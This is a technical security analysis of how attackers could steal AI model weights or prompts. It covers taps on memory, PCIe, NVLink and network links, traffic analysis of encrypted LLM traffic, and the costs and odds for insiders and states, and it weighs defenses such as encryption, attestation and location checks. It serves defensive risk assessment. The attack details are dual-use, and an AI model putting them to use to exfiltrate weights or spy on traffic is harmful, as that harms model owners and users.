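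Weights in storage are the easiest data to protect. The operator can keep the files encrypted and decrypt them only in the server's memory, so they never cross the network in readable form. This may slow loading a little but doesn't affect the model once it is running.

Encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder because RDMA bypasses the operating system. Inavolu and Hasan note that TLS and the operating system's network encryption can't protect this traffic, and they show a KV cache crossing the network unencrypted as a result. The network card has to do the encryption instead.

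| Method | What it protects | Direct GPU-to-GPU transfers | Readable inside switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS in software | Data between two programs | Not covered | No |
| MACsec in the network card | One Ethernet link at a time | Covered | Yes |
| IPsec or PSP in the network card | Data between two network cards | Covered | No |
| Ultra Ethernet's security layer | Data between two network cards | Covered, on hardware that supports it | No |

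MACsec, an encryption standard for Ethernet links, stops someone with a splitter from reading the packets on a cable. But each switch decrypts the packets and re-encrypts them for the next cable, so an attacker who mirrors a port on the switch may still get readable data. IPsec, an older standard for internet traffic, and PSP, which Google developed, can keep data encrypted from one network card to the other. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* recommends combining several of these methods.

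Encryption done by the network card does not protect the PCIe wires between the card and the GPU. The card encrypts the data only after fetching it from the GPU, so a tap on those wires could read it first.

Current hardware is fast enough to encrypt at least some of this traffic. NVIDIA lists MACsec, IPsec and PSP as functions of its ConnectX-8 card, and said at Hot Chips (2025) that the card would encrypt network traffic at its full speed. The card supports two 400 Gb/s Ethernet links or one 800 Gb/s InfiniBand link. ServeTheHome reports that the newer BlueField-4, a network card with its own processor (a data processing unit, or DPU), encrypts 800 Gb/s Ethernet as the data passes through. However, a Rubin GPU has 1.6 Tb/s of network bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, so protecting all its traffic would require twice that speed.

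MACsec encryption uses little extra bandwidth, adding up to 32 bytes to each packet, which is less than 1% of an RDMA packet with 4,096 bytes of data. Delay, chip area and the work of managing keys for thousands of connections are more likely to deter operators. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* lists low delay and reasonable chip area among the requirements for encryption in AI clusters.

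MACsec was designed for Ethernet and IPsec for internet packets, so neither directly protects native InfiniBand traffic. It is unclear whether the encryption circuits in ConnectX-8 also work when the card is in InfiniBand mode. InfiniBand can divide a network into partitions that keep customers apart, but partitions don't encrypt anything and wouldn't stop a splitter from copying the traffic. Software could encrypt the data before sending it, but this would add work for the CPU or GPU.

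NVIDIA's confidential mode doesn't solve the problem either, because as of August 2025 it didn't work with these direct transfers. The CPU's virtual machine could still encrypt data from a protected GPU and send it over the network, but this route is slower. Vera Rubin's protection covers a single rack, according to StorageReview, so an operator who connects several racks would probably have to turn on network encryption separately.

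It is also unclear how widely operators use encryption inside AI clusters. Rambus' *The Evolving Landscape of AI/HPC Connectivity* associates MACsec with links between data centers, and IPsec with RDMA over Ethernet. The organisers of NetDevConf, a Linux networking conference, note that job-scheduling software can't see which servers offer RDMA with MACsec. Inavolu and Hasan propose a way to make this visible. Their prototype runs RDMA in software on a DPU, so it is better evidence of how to manage the encryption than of how fast it could be.

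Cankaya and colleagues write that unencrypted traffic inside data centers is "not unusual", but their evidence is a Microsoft guide to gateways, not a survey of AI clusters. Together these sources suggest that many internal links are unencrypted, but they don't show how many. A company sending its weights to a rented cluster would need to ask the operator whether each network is encrypted, because encryption on the storage network is little evidence that the links between GPUs are encrypted too.

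### Packet sizes and timing

As on PCIe, encryption usually leaves packet sizes visible. TLS adds a roughly constant number of bytes to each message, so longer pieces of text still produce longer messages. When a service sends its answer a few tokens at a time, an eavesdropper can see the length of each piece and the pauses between pieces.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent 60 prompts to each of ten small open models, 100 times each, and trained a classifier on the encrypted traffic. The classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. It also sorted prompts into six categories, such as code generation and summarisation, with 76.7% accuracy (17% for guessing).

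These figures probably overstate what an eavesdropper could do on a busy network. The classifier was trained on labelled examples from every model and chose among only ten. Pouryousef and colleagues also assumed the attacker could separate one conversation from the next. Rewording the prompts made the models harder, but not impossible, to identify.

Commercial services have a similar problem. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from encrypted traffic to 28 commercial models. They estimated that if one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic, an attacker could find 5% to 20% of those conversations without a false alarm for 17 of the models. Padding messages, grouping tokens and adding dummy packets each helped, but none stopped the attack completely.

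Both experiments concern traffic between users and a service, and there is less evidence about traffic inside a cluster. *FLARE* (2025) used encrypted wireless traffic to tell two types of neural network apart while many devices trained them together. This falls far short of showing that the design of a large language model can be identified from traffic on a data center's cables.

An attacker could still estimate a model's size from the amount of traffic, using simple arithmetic. Suppose every server has a full copy of the model and shares its gradients after each training step. With a common method of summing gradients across many servers, each server sends about twice the size of the gradients. If each of a server's eight network links sends 50 GB per step, the gradients take up about 200 GB, which suggests 100 billion weights at two bytes each. The time between bursts also shows how fast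 training is going. The attacker would need to know or guess how the software splits the work, since sharding changes the calculation.

The size of a KV cache transfer similarly gives the length of the prompt. In the earlier example, dividing 3.3 GB by 327,680 bytes gives about 10,000 tokens. This works best when the attacker knows the model and can tell one transfer from another.

Hiding these patterns would take dummy traffic, as on PCIe, with packets of fixed size sent at a fixed rate. Cankaya and colleagues propose holding packets and releasing them on a schedule, to prevent a cluster's operator from hiding messages in the packets' timing. The same method would make the timing less informative to an eavesdropper. They consider delays of 10 to 100 milliseconds, which a person reading an answer would hardly notice. The delays would matter more in training, because GPUs may exchange data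 many times in each step and have to wait for the slowest transfer.

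## Equipment, server access and the risk of being noticed

A tap can capture a model only while a machine is loading or running it. HBM, like other DRAM, stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the memory has to refresh its contents every few tens of milliseconds. Once the power is off, the data fade within seconds or minutes, depending on the temperature. By the time someone got a stolen GPU to a laboratory, its memory would no longer hold the model.

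Researchers have chilled ordinary memory modules to slow this fading, then read them in another computer. This method is of little use against HBM, because nobody could separate a stack from its package and connect it to a new processor in the few minutes available. It also fails against the memory of a confidential virtual machine, because the attacker would recover only ciphertext.

Some secrets remain in a server when the power is off. Its solid-state drives keep any local copy of the weights, and if the operator hasn't encrypted that copy, removing the drives is far easier than tapping a wire. The CPU also keeps the permanent secrets used to derive its attestation key, so an attacker can extract that key from a machine that has never held anyone's model.

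### Going to the model, or bringing it to the tap

To record a model where it already runs, an attacker has to install a tap in a working server. Memory modules and GPUs can normally be removed only with the power off, so installing the tap wipes the model from memory. The tap then has to work when the server restarts and reloads the model. A crude tap may fail at this stage, because the processor checks its memory and tunes each fast link before using it. Network fibre is easier to tap, since a technician can insert a splitter while the servers keep running.

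An attacker can instead prepare a machine in private and get the model's owner to send the weights there. The attacker can then take months, ruin several servers and use equipment that would not fit in a data-center aisle. Attestation should prevent this, but a typical report identifies a chip and its software without showing who has the machine or where it is.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses such hardware, gives Google Cloud as an example. Google publishes the firmware that its TDX virtual machines use. Anyone can run it on their own Xeon server at home, and the resulting report looks the same as one from Google's data centers, because Google doesn't sign a statement tying the CPU to its buildings. (The post adds that Google was reportedly working on such a link.)

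The owner of a genuine server can therefore tap a properly protected virtual machine and still pass attestation. This attack, like the use of TEE.fail's stolen keys, works only if the customer accepts an unfamiliar machine. An attacker targeting a company that knows who supplies its servers would have to divert the weights or tamper with the servers before delivery.

### Comparing the targets

Several of the prices and most of the downtimes in this table are rough estimates, because nobody publishes the actual figures. "Encryption on" means that confidential mode is on for everything inside the server and that the network card encrypts traffic on the cables outside it.

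| Target | Equipment and price | Skill | Downtime | Gain with encryption off | Gain with encryption on | Shown in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socketed server memory | Probing interposer: $159 in parts for DDRop; under $1,000 for TEE.fail, including the analyser | Hobbyist soldering, expert software | Minutes | One channel's share of weights, prompts and keys | Attestation keys; with DDRop on Intel TDX in its default mode, a virtual machine's whole memory | Yes, on CPU servers |
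| Soldered memory | Soldering station, an interposer per chip and a fast analyser: probably over $100,000 | Expert repair technician and signal engineers | Days, or minutes to swap in a prepared card | About 3% of the weights per GDDR chip | Possibly the addresses the GPU reads | Not on an accelerator |
| HBM | Chip laboratory, from $300 an hour for a laser microscope, and custom development: probably millions | Several specialist teams | Weeks or more | Readable weights, if a tap can be made to work | The same on NVIDIA GPUs, as far as is known | No |
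| PCIe | Protocol analyser and interposer: about $100,000 to a few hundred thousand, less to rent | Test engineer, then months of decoding | Minutes for a plug-in card, hours for a GPU module | Weights during loading; prompts and answers | Sizes, timing and some command details | Yes, with small networks on consumer cards |
| NVLink | Custom tap and decoder: probably millions | Team of high-speed signal engineers | Hours | Activations; weights in some training runs | Sizes and timing | No |
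| Network | Splitters, network cards and storage: probably a few thousand dollars per link | Network technician | Seconds to minutes per link | Weights during loading; prompts, answers and KV caches | Sizes and timing | Tapping is routine; no known theft of a model |

For most targets, labour costs more than equipment. If three engineers who each earn $200,000 a year spend a year on an attack, their pay comes to $600,000, nearly 4,000 times the price of DDRop's parts. Published designs remove much of that cost for later attackers, but only for socketed memory. An attacker targeting NVLink would have to pay for all the development without knowing whether it would succeed.

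Without encryption, the network is the most attractive target, because the equipment is cheap and a weights file arrives in order. If every link is encrypted, an attacker on the network can see only the size and timing of the traffic, and server memory is the only target where researchers have shown that a physical attack can still expose readable data.

### Levels of capability

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, sorts attackers into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). OC1 is roughly one person with some training, a few days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider with much less money but much better access. OC4 is 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and the backing of a state. OC5 is 1,000 people with years of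 time, up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of public research.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on protecting AI companies' research ideas, reprints these definitions unchanged.

RAND also used expert opinion to estimate how likely each kind of attacker is to succeed with each of 38 methods. It asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only basic security, so the estimates overstate an attacker's chances against a well-guarded data center. A method also counts as successful if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights. The experts disagreed more about physical attacks than about ordinary hacking.

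### A technician with minutes at a rack

A technician can install a network splitter or a DDRop board in a few minutes. A low-level attacker could afford either device, but the main obstacle is physical access, which a technician already has and a hobbyist lacks. RAND gives OC1 and OC2 attackers at most a 20% chance of getting direct physical access to a sensitive system, compared with 40–60% for OC3, the level that includes insiders.

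The rest of the DDRop attack requires control of the server's software, which a technician may not have. A partner who has hacked the server could do that part remotely, since De Meulemeester and colleagues describe the physical work as a brief, one-time visit. The technician may not know what the board does. RAND gives an OC3 group a 60–80% chance of success with bribery, so a criminal group with good hackers could plausibly hire a technician to do the physical work.

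A PCIe tap is less practical for a single short visit. An interposer fits quickly under a plug-in card, but the analyser, which may be bulky, has to stay beside the server until the model loads. Probing soldered memory, HBM or NVLink takes too long for one visit.

The technician also has to get the recording out. A 1 TB copy of the weights fits on a finger-sized drive, but collecting the drive requires a second visit. Sending the copy over the network avoids that visit but exposes the theft to anyone monitoring traffic.

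### An insider who can come back

Repeated access solves several of these problems. An insider could move one PCIe analyser between eight GPUs as the server reloads the same model, and collect the full drives each time. If a first attempt fails, the insider has time to adjust the equipment and try again.

The insider could also prepare hardware at home. Fitting interposers to a GDDR card takes days, but installing the finished card in place of one of the same model takes minutes. Nobody has shown such a card working at full speed. It would also have a different identity key from the original, so an operator who checks each GPU's key against an inventory would notice the swap.

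With these methods, an insider could realistically tap server memory, PCIe and the network. Tapping NVLink or HBM would still require a laboratory and a specialist team, which few insiders have.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is for facilities meant to resist OC5 operations. It requires two authorised people to be present at all times in areas that hold protected models, and a continuous escort for anyone without the highest clearance, including a vendor's repair staff. These rules would make it much harder to fit a tap unseen, but they depend on the second person knowing what a normal server looks like inside, because a small board under a memory module is easy to mistake for part of the machine.

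### The operator or owner of the machine

An operator has unlimited time with the hardware and controls the firmware and hypervisor from the start. Guards and cameras don't protect against the operator, who controls them too. The operator only has to deceive the customer, who accesses the machine over a network.

An operator rarely needs a tap if the server doesn't use confidential computing, because ordinary administrator tools can copy the weights. When confidential computing is on, tapping PCIe, NVLink or the network reveals mainly the size and timing of transfers, and almost no operator can tap HBM. Server memory is therefore the practical target, and an operator can attack it with the $159 board.

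RAND's levels fit this attacker poorly. They measure people, money and time, and most are defined for an attacker who starts outside the organisation. A hobbyist who rents out one server has an OC1 budget but better physical access to it than many intelligence agencies could get to somebody else's data center.

Large cloud companies have much more to lose. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing, arguing that ordering staff to steal from customers makes no business sense when one whistleblower could destroy the company. This argument is a good reason to trust a large cloud more than an unknown host. It applies less well to a rogue employee, who doesn't bear the company's losses, or to a government that can order the company to cooperate.

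### A state that can intercept or compel

Intelligence agencies at OC4 and OC5 can tamper with servers before they reach the data center. A tap installed during shipping causes no downtime, does not appear on the data center's cameras, and is already in place when the operator first measures the server's performance. RAND estimates that attacks through an organisation's equipment and services have an over 80% chance of success at both levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that compromising hardware suppliers is much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who lack the access and contacts in manufacturing.

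A state could also afford the custom cartridge that tapping an NVLink rack would probably require. It would have to build the cartridge for a specific rack model, get it through acceptance tests, and arrange for someone to collect the data. OC4's budget of $10 million might cover this, but OC5's would allow for more failed attempts.

It is doubtful that even an OC5 attacker could tap HBM. RAND's experts gave OC4 a 20–40% chance of penetrating physical hardware security and OC5 a 40–60% chance. These estimates cover protected hardware in general, and HBM is probably harder than average because its wires are so small and the processor has to keep running. But national security experts told RAND that most sophisticated state attacks never become public, so the lack of a published HBM tap is weaker evidence that states can't do it than that universities or criminals can't.

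Compelling an operator to help would often be simpler. A company that must obey a legal order could let agents install a tap, or could change the firmware itself. The Ritual engineer's post gives the example of national security letters, which can forbid the recipient from telling the customer. The US government issued over 11,000 of them in 2023. Other legal orders would be a better example, because these letters cover records about customers and not the contents of their files. The post also speculates that Intel and AMD keep enough secret material to reconstruct a CPU's keys. If so, a state with power over the chip maker might not need to extract the keys from the CPU.

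### What would give a tap away

The most visible sign of an attack is a server going offline. The operator's monitoring software records the time, and a training run may stop. However, repairs are so common that an attack could easily pass for one. If a data center has 10,000 servers and each needs one repair a year, technicians open about 27 servers a day. Guards can't treat every repair as an attack, but a second technician could inspect each server before it returns to service.

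A slow memory bus is another clue, since WireTap and TEE.fail both needed one. Firmware reports the memory speed, but an attacker who controls the firmware could make it report the normal speed. A customer could measure the speed from inside the virtual machine, and a large drop would show despite any noise from other customers' workloads. DDRop runs at full speed, so this test would not detect it.

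PCIe links also report their speed. To use cheaper equipment, an attacker might force a 16-lane link down to 2.5 Gb/s per lane, which would limit the link to 4 GB/s. Loading 125 GB onto a GPU would then take at least 31 seconds instead of two. Slow loading has many innocent causes, such as slow storage, but storage doesn't affect the link's reported speed, so an operator could set an alarm for any GPU whose link starts below its rated speed.

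Fast links correct or resend damaged data, so a mediocre tap may increase the error counts without stopping the model. The best warning is a lasting change in those counts that begins just after someone has worked on the machine. Operators who only watch for complete failures would miss it.

Fibre taps leave a particularly clear trace because most transceivers measure the light they receive. At the losses given earlier, an even splitter could cut the light to 40% of its previous level, and a 70/30 splitter to 58%. Dirt on a connector can have a similar effect, but the operator can easily check for this by cleaning the connector and measuring again. If the splitter has been there since the network was built, the operator has no earlier reading to compare with.

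Attestation is a poor way to detect taps, because both a passive probe and DDRop can work without making it fail. A failed check is more likely to indicate a replaced GPU or altered firmware than a tap.

Seals show that someone has opened a server, but only if somebody checks them and the attacker can't get new ones. Cameras record who was at the rack, but a malicious repair may look just like an ordinary one. Alarms help against intruders from outside, though some attacks take about as long as the guards' response. The alarm rules that Thiergart and colleagues adopt from US standards for classified facilities allow 5 or 15 minutes for a response, depending on how secrets are stored in the room. DDRop's board takes minutes to install, and the Ritual engineer estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. Even if the guards arrived too late, the operator would know to take nearby servers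 out of service and look inside them.

Liquid cooling makes some taps harder to install. In a liquid-cooled tray, metal plates cover the hottest chips, and hoses carry coolant through them. The tray's couplings seal themselves, so technicians can usually slide it out, but removing the plates takes longer and risks a leak, which sensors in the rack may detect. Liquid cooling therefore protects the GPU packages and anything soldered near them, but does little to protect network cables or the NVLink connectors behind the tray.

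Existing guidance gives operators little help with these signs. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compared common data-center security standards with the needs of AI training and found that some of the points where an operator would inspect traffic don't exist around accelerators. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, covers the computing systems but leaves the building, supply chain and staff to separate work, although physical taps involve all of these at once.

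### Checking where a chip is

If customers knew that a machine was in a guarded building, they could rule out an attacker who has the server at home. Several methods of checking this are in use or under development.

One defense is for the data center's operator to vouch for its chips. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular CPU, using an identifier that already appears in the CPU's attestation reports. According to the Ritual engineer's post, resetting the CPU changes this identifier, so reports forged under the old one would no longer match a current endorsement. But Intel had not yet released the tools, and no one had announced an equivalent for AMD. Microsoft's Azure already signs such statements through its own system.

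Proof of Cloud, a joint effort by several blockchain projects, instead sends people to confirm that a CPU is in a provider's data center. This works even if the provider won't sign anything, but someone has to check every CPU, which would be slow for a large AI cluster. A witness can also only confirm where the CPU was on the day of the visit.

A third method measures distance by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds puts the chip within about 200 km, since the signal has to travel both ways. This can show that a chip hasn't left a country, but it can't distinguish a guarded data hall from a garage in the same city. It also fails if an attacker has extracted the signing key, because a small computer near the trusted server can then answer for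 a chip on another continent.

The US Congress is considering location checks for a different purpose, to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill, the Chip Security Act, allows location to be checked through inspections, company statements or timed signals from the chip. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA staff had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could implement the measures. An industry group that includes NVIDIA had called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

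The Chip Security Act may soon become law. In November 2026, senators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed in early December to add three chip-export bills to the defence bill, and the Chip Security Act is probably among them.

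Even a reliable version would do little against taps, because an operator can tap a chip without moving it. Inspections could help if inspectors opened the servers. But as Rehman notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), inspections are only one of about four options, and the US Commerce Department would decide which to use. The bill also describes them as "periodic", so they needn't be a surprise, and an owner who knew the date could remove a memory interposer beforehand.

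### Lists of approved chips

Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter rule: customers should release secrets only to specific CPUs they know are in secure locations. An attacker's home server would not receive them, even with a valid attestation report. The list of approved CPUs should also cover GPUs and record which GPU belongs with which CPU, because the TEE.fail attack used a genuine GPU report from another computer.

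An AI company with its own data centers can make such a list easily, because it already keeps an inventory and can record each chip's identity on delivery. In an open blockchain network, the list defeats much of the purpose, which is to let strangers join. Many networks have accepted this drawback. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail either already had controls beyond attestation or added them.

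The list doesn't stop someone from tapping an approved machine, and it fails if an attacker extracts an approved CPU's key, perhaps while the server is in transit. Resetting the CPU's identity after delivery would help with a key stolen earlier, but a tap hidden in the server could steal the new key too, so operators would need to inspect the hardware before adding it to the list. Checking a random sample isn't enough to find a targeted attack. If an attacker has altered one server out of 10,000 and the operator opens 500, the chance of finding it is 5%.

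### Enclosures that respond to tampering

Banks and certificate authorities keep important keys in hardware security modules, small computers that erase their keys when their casing detects drilling or cutting. A similar casing around an AI server or GPU could protect every wire inside it, including those that carry unencrypted data.

AI servers are harder to enclose. They give off many kilowatts of heat, so coolant pipes have to pass through the casing, along with thick power cables and fast network links. They also need frequent repairs, and each repair would require an authorised way to open the casing and reseal it. A false alarm that erased a single GPU could interrupt a training run on thousands of others.

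Protecting a GPU is easier in one respect than protecting a hardware security module, because cutting the power is enough to remove the weights, as long as the attacker needs more than a few minutes to reach the wires. The casing would still need a battery to detect someone who opens it while the server is off and installs a tap before the next start-up.

Thiergart and colleagues require tamper protection for the processor's computing circuits and for accelerator memory that holds readable data, but do not specify a mechanism. They note that hardware security features take years to develop. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

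RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic. It concludes that operators can use proven technology to build facilities that resist the most advanced state attackers. Its design relies on restricted physical access, software fixed in advance, and one-way data links. This is consistent with the doubts about tamper-proof accelerators, because a guarded building can keep attackers away from chips that aren't tamper-proof. However, the approach helps only customers who trust the building's operator.

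### Stolen passwords and bribed staff

Most attackers who want a model's weights have easier options than tapping a wire. RAND gives even an OC1 attacker a 40–60% chance of success with exposed passwords or other credentials, rising to 60–80% for OC3 and over 80% for OC4 and OC5. It rates tricking employees as at least as likely to succeed at every level. It gives OC1 to OC3 attackers at most a 20% chance of success by penetrating physical hardware security. The comparison is rough, because a stolen password may be only the first step, but the gap is wide. Someone who can bribe a technician to fit a tap might also do better to bribe an engineer who can copy the weights. A tap makes more sense when no employee or administrator can read the weights, which is what confidential computing is meant to achieve. Physical attacks may therefore become more attractive as companies get better at stopping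 the others.
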